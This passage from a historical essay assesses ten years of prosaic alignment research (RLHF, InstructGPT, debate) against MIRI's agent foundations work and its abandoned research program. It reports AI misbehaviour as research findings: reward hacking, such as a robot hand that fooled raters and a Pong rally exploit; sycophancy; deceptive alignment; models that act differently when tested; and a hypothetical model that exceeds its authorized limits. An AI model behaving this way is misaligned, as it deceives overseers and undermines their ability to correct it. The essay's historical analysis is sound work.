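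The model also includes only two kinds of AGI. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, described a range of assumptions about how similar future systems would be to present ones. People who expect close similarity tend to test existing systems, and others tend to work from first principles or look for safer designs. She thought the middle of the range was relatively neglected. An AGI that combined deep learning with one important new idea would fall in the middle, and most critics of deep learning expected something like that. If that kind was the most likely, the best research might have been neither Christiano's nor MIRI's, and how much of either transferred to it would have mattered even more than it does in the two-kind model.

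## What the two lines of research produced

In 2016 nobody could measure how tractable either line of research was, or how much of it would transfer to another kind of AGI. The results of the next ten years give some evidence about both. They also test Christiano's claim that researchers could study prosaic alignment almost as well in 2016 as they could if prosaic AGI already existed. The best test is a series of experiments on human feedback that began in 2017 and led to a commercial product about five years later.

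### Learning from two-second video clips

Since 2015, Christiano had been writing about training AI on people's evaluations of its actions. He later recalled that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to grade all of it would cost far too much.

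In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got around this by training a second neural network to predict what people would prefer. The first network controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behavior, each lasting a second or two, and picks the better one. The second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign scores that match these choices. The first network is trained to raise its predicted score, and the person then compares clips of its new behavior. People had to judge less than 1 percent of the first network's behavior.

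Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total scores that the predictor gives to the two clips. The method takes the chance that a person prefers the first clip to be

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 50 percent if the two scores are equal, and about 88 percent if the first score is higher by 2. Gradient descent adjusts the predictor to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under the formula. Because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

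On eight simulated robotics tasks, a program trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, the same kind of learning program did better with human feedback than with the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The method could also teach behavior that nobody knew how to write a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

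None of this was expensive. An Atari run used about $25 of computing and $36 of labor at the US minimum wage.

The failures were as informative as the successes. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When this stand-in gave all its feedback at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up extremely long rallies. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites a robot hand from the same project as an early sign that the method can reward deception. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to do so. People could watch this on video in 2017, a year after it had been a thought experiment about overseers.

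### From Atari to a product

The next step was language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. Labelers read four continuations of a text and picked the best. A language model that only tries to please the reward predictor may drift into gibberish that happens to score well, so Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty. If *r* is the predicted reward, π the probability that the trained model gives to a text, and ρ the probability that the original model gave to it, the model tries to maximize

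*r* − β log(π/ρ).

The penalty grows as the trained model comes to favor text that the original model found unlikely, and β sets how much this matters.

With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to write in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. On the harder task of summarizing articles, the model mostly copied whole sentences after 60,000 comparisons. Labelers liked its summaries better than ones people had written, but not better than the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their labelers only 46 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for one another and 25 percent for guessing.

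The training had worked, but the model had learned to produce what tired labelers would choose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed this mainly by managing the labelers better. The researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. When choosing between two summaries, labelers now agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

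*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. In comparisons with the original GPT-3 at the same size, the contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the information in the request, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

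In 2017 Christiano wanted an aligned system to be almost as cheap and capable as an unaligned one. By that standard InstructGPT did well. Its reinforcement learning used about 1.6 percent as much computing as the original training of GPT-3. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although very little of its feedback involved either.

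InstructGPT still made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It was much more offensive than GPT-3 when asked to be, as one would expect of a system that had learned to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

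OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later.

### What had to wait for better models

Christiano's 2016 claim holds up well for the basic method. The reinforcement learning programs in the 2017 experiments dated from 2015 and 2016, and other researchers had already learned rewards from people's comparisons in much simpler settings. Researchers didn't need an AGI, or even a good language model, to find out that a learned reward can stand in for a person and that a program will exploit the reward's flaws.

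The work on language did have to wait. Christiano tried a version in mid-2017 with LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and have a first prototype of amplification, the scheme that Yudkowsky criticized, by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Nobody could use a program that plays Atari games to study whether a system follows the intention behind a request, because such a program can't read requests.

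Researchers had to wait longer to try the proposals for overseeing systems that know more than people do. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving developed at OpenAI, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer can still tell when one side has exposed a flaw in the other's case. Debate and amplification both train on expensive human judgments, so they needed something like RLHF first. In 2021 OpenAI tried a simple version of amplification's division of labor. A model summarized passages of a book and then summarized the summaries, so that people could check each step without reading the whole book.

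Christiano had expected this sort of work to start producing interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He said in 2023 that he had been off by a factor of about 100.

That is a large error for someone who thought the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016. His formula that year for how much researchers could lose by not knowing the design did not account for experiments that would be impossible for six years. The main obstacle turned out to be that nobody could build the systems yet. Even a researcher who had known in 2016 exactly what GPT-4 would look like could not have tested debate on it.

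He could reply that theoretical work was possible throughout, and he left OpenAI in 2021 to return to it. But he also wrote in 2023 that he expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. This may be partly because more people will be working on safety by then, but his stated reason was that only such systems can show the interesting failures, such as deceiving an overseer, and let people study them. His view is close to what the people who wanted to wait had said in 2016, although he thought early work on the basic recipe would still help.

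### What foundational research produced

The strongest result of agent foundations, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), came out two months before Christiano's essay. The paper describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and improves these probabilities as it computes. It addresses the problem of logical uncertainty, which Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, had used as her example of a hidden confusion about intelligence.

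In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explained the idea as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast makes unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

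Suppose the reasoner sets prices for a long series of statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7," all about distant digits it can't yet compute. If it keeps each price at 30 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each statement. The trader collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents per share, indefinitely. No trader can profit this way from a logical inductor, so its prices must approach 10 cents unless some fast method predicts the digits better. The same condition implies that a logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical facts long before it can prove them, and that it comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

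This solves a problem that had looked philosophical. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. There is no sign that developers have used it to build or check a neural network. These limits matter less if the theorem is meant to remove confusion than if it is meant to help align a particular machine.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) singled out two later theories as the most interesting work MIRI had published that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Taylor had raised the same difficulty about "Knows What It Knows" learning. Engineers who train language models face it too, but no one has yet turned infra-Bayesianism into something they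 can use.

Other researchers have taken up the ideas more than the theorems. The best example is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four others, including Garrabrant. It calls the training procedure the "base optimizer" because the procedure searches for a network that does well. That network may itself work by searching for ways to achieve an objective, in which case it is a "mesa-optimizer." Similarly, natural selection produced people, who make plans for purposes other than having children. Inner alignment is the problem of making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the one it was trained for.

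This is Taylor's argument about planning in the subsystems, restated for people who train neural networks. Researchers who study them now use the vocabulary routinely, and Christiano himself lists deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training only because doing so will give it an opportunity later, among the main open questions about RLHF. Hubinger later did openly prosaic work at MIRI. In 2020 he compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them variations on amplification and debate.

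In a smaller example, Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, worked with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how a program that learns what people want can manipulate the learning process. Leike and Legg had also worked on the 2017 preference experiments.

It is hard to say how much transfer this amounts to. If we count finished mathematics, very little of agent foundations has helped with neural networks so far, certainly much less than the 30 percent that would have made it a good hedge in the earlier model. If we count the questions people ask about neural networks, the share is larger, but researchers might have reached the same questions by watching programs cheat at Pong. Christiano was fairly dismissive, and thought much of the older work on alignment dealt with problems that RLHF solves rather than the important ways RLHF fails. Inner alignment is an exception,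 since it is one of those ways.

Transfer in the other direction remains untested. Christiano expected prosaic alignment work to help if AGI came from some other method, but no other method has come close enough to AGI to test this.

### MIRI's verdict on its own search

In 2017 MIRI began searching for a replacement for gradient descent. This project was separate from agent foundations and went worse. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work was slow, and they thought AGI might arrive before it could matter.

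MIRI did not conclude that the prosaic researchers had been right. Soares remained pessimistic about nearly every proposal he had seen, and MIRI said its next projects would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. Some of its staff still hoped to rescue the theory. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't tell how close it came. They also can't learn much from how it failed, whereas Christiano had argued that a failed attempt at prosaic alignment would at least show people where the obstacle was.

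In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked which of its past projects had been successes. An employee, giving his own opinion, called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because the team did a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. He described a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it. (He probably meant the project that began in 2017.)

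His second judgment is reasonable in principle, since a bet with a small chance of an enormous payoff usually loses, but the same could be said of any failed long shot. To assess it, we would need to know what chance MIRI gave the project in 2017 and what else it might have done with the money, and MIRI has published little about either. His first judgment is easier to check. Logical induction met the standards the researchers had set themselves, but whether it succeeded for alignment depends on the transfer, which has mostly not happened yet.

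### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, some people in AI safety thought prosaic alignment had done harm. A system that does what its users want is easier to sell, so RLHF may have attracted money to AI and sped up the development of dangerous systems. It may also hide problems, because developers have less reason to search for deeper faults in a model that has learned to look well behaved.

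Christiano replied to these critics in 2023 that RLHF had mattered little to the companies' profits so far, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Where RLHF did matter, he argued, companies would have adopted it anyway. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that keeping AI bad at following instructions was a poor way to buy time, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more suddenly. If RLHF hid problems, he added, researchers could still study models trained without it.

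He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early work on training language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One critic thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. The gap narrowed once he and Christiano compared assumptions. The critic assumed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of it, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. They still disagreed about how much of the effect of ChatGPT's release to blame on RLHF.

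The experiments give the critic some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a version that had only imitated good answers, which seems like more than a marginal improvement. They also wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. This gives companies a commercial reason to do alignment research. Still, the preference rate does not measure how much more people would pay for the preferred answers, and Christiano was right that OpenAI had other ways to make a pleasant chatbot.

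The critic also pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it can't claim much credit for its benefits. Christiano answered that they did it before it was commercially important, which gave the field a head start on the harder problems that come next. This is consistent, but it makes the value of the early work depend on what people did with the head start. Debate and amplification mostly did not work on the models of those years. Christiano said the strongest argument against the impact of his work was that the field could have let others develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to small models.

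On balance, RLHF probably sped up commercial AI somewhat, more plausibly by weeks than by years. Someone in 2016 could have foreseen the direction of this effect, because Christiano wanted aligned systems to be competitive, and people would buy competitive systems.

### What present systems show about feasibility

MIRI's main objection to prosaic alignment was that it would not work. Ten years later, hundreds of millions of people use systems that came out of this research, which usually do what people ask. The document adapted from guidance for Anthropic's staff called most current models pretty well aligned, but its title included the phrase "a hard, unsolved problem."

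On a hopeful reading, the easy part of alignment has gone better than the pessimists of 2016 would have guessed. A modest amount of feedback changes how a model behaves even on requests it wasn't trained for, and training a system to follow human intentions has cost little compared with building it. Christiano wrote in 2023 that nearly all the arguments that this approach will fail apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether deceptive alignment would appear despite simple precautions, and thought the existing arguments showed that it was plausible but could not justify 90 percent confidence rather than 50. If he is right, people may be able to align systems slightly smarter than themselves and then use those systems to help with the rest of the problem.

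Yudkowsky and Soares take the other view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build AI far more capable than people, the AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Developers grow these systems instead of designing them, and very few of the goals such a system might end up with are compatible with human survival. Good behavior today is weak evidence against this because, as Taylor had argued, a system with the wrong goals may cooperate as long as that helps it.

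The MIRI employee who defended agent foundations also claimed that current systems confirm MIRI's predictions, citing deception, hacking, and the pursuit of crude substitutes for what people want. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists related findings, such as the tendency of larger models trained with RLHF to agree insincerely with whatever the user seems to believe. These problems are real, but they confirm a part of the argument that both sides shared, since Christiano expected them too and the Atari experiments had already produced some of them. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that an AI can be unsafe in many ways without killing everyone, and that ruling out the milder outcomes would take detailed knowledge of how these systems work.

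Even a clear failure could support both readings. Suppose a company with long experience of RLHF finds in internal tests that its newest model does not reliably stay within its authorized limits, and decides not to release it. Staying within them is one of the most basic things an operator could want.

A pessimist could say that models were getting better at reaching their objectives but no more reliable about respecting limits. An optimist could say that the tests found the fault and the company held the model back, which is how an iterative approach is supposed to work. The optimist's answer depends on tests revealing faults, so it would not apply to a model that recognizes a test and behaves well until it is over. We can't tell from either reading how close anyone is to building such a model.

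Evidence of this kind should only slightly move someone who began undecided, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance that people can align prosaic AGI in time, and thinks mostly cooperative chatbots were 90 percent likely if they can and 75 percent likely if they can't. Learning that such chatbots exist raises her estimate to about 55 percent. If she then learned of a failure like the imagined one, and considered it 50 percent likely if alignment is feasible and 70 percent likely if it isn't, her estimate would drop to 46 percent. Other people would choose other numbers, but to end up near 5 or 95 percent they would have to think one side had ruled out cooperative chatbots or failures of this kind, and neither side did.

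Prosaic alignment has produced results, which undermines the extreme claim that it was not worth attempting because nothing could come of it. The claim that prosaic alignment will fail when it matters most is about as strong as it was in 2016.

### What more prosaic research might have changed

We can only guess what would have happened if the field had put another ten or twenty people on prosaic alignment in 2014 or 2015, but the history suggests which steps more people could have sped up and which they could not.

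The 2017 experiments could probably have happened about a year earlier. They needed a small team with good engineers, a few dollars of labor per run, and learning programs that were already public or about to be. The gap from 2017 to 2019 would have been harder to shorten, because the team was waiting for a language model worth training. After that, some of the time went into infrastructure and into finding out that labelers needed better instructions, and extra people might have saved another year. On these guesses, something like InstructGPT would have appeared in early 2021 instead of 2022, shortly after GPT-3.

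A system like ChatGPT might then have come a year early as well, which by the critics' reasoning would have been harmful. The safety researchers could have avoided some of the harm by publishing less or staying away from products, but they would have lost the evidence from real users.

The benefit of the extra year would have depended on how researchers used it. Most of them could not have spent it on debate between AI systems, since the models were too weak. They could have tested debate with people playing both sides, which needs no AI, to see whether judges can tell good arguments from bad ones on subjects they don't understand. They could have studied how labelers make mistakes before any model had learned to exploit their habits. They could also have done more work like *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which required a clear argument but no computing power.

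The most plausible gain is more trained researchers. By 2022 the large companies wanted to hire researchers who knew how to train models on human feedback and also cared about what would happen when the models became smarter than their overseers. Very few existed, and training one takes years. A field that had started with twenty people instead of three or four might have had a few hundred by then. Such a field is much less likely to have solved the central problem, how to oversee a system that understands more than its judges do, since the people who worked on it full time after 2017, with better models every year, have not solved it.

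MIRI's own staff would have made a smaller difference than these numbers suggest. They were mostly mathematicians, and the experiments needed people who could get unstable learning programs to work. MIRI spent the money it raised in 2017 on the search for a new foundation. If it had instead hired people with those skills, they would have arrived just as OpenAI and DeepMind were building similar teams. They might have added an independent group willing to look for failures that a company would rather not find.
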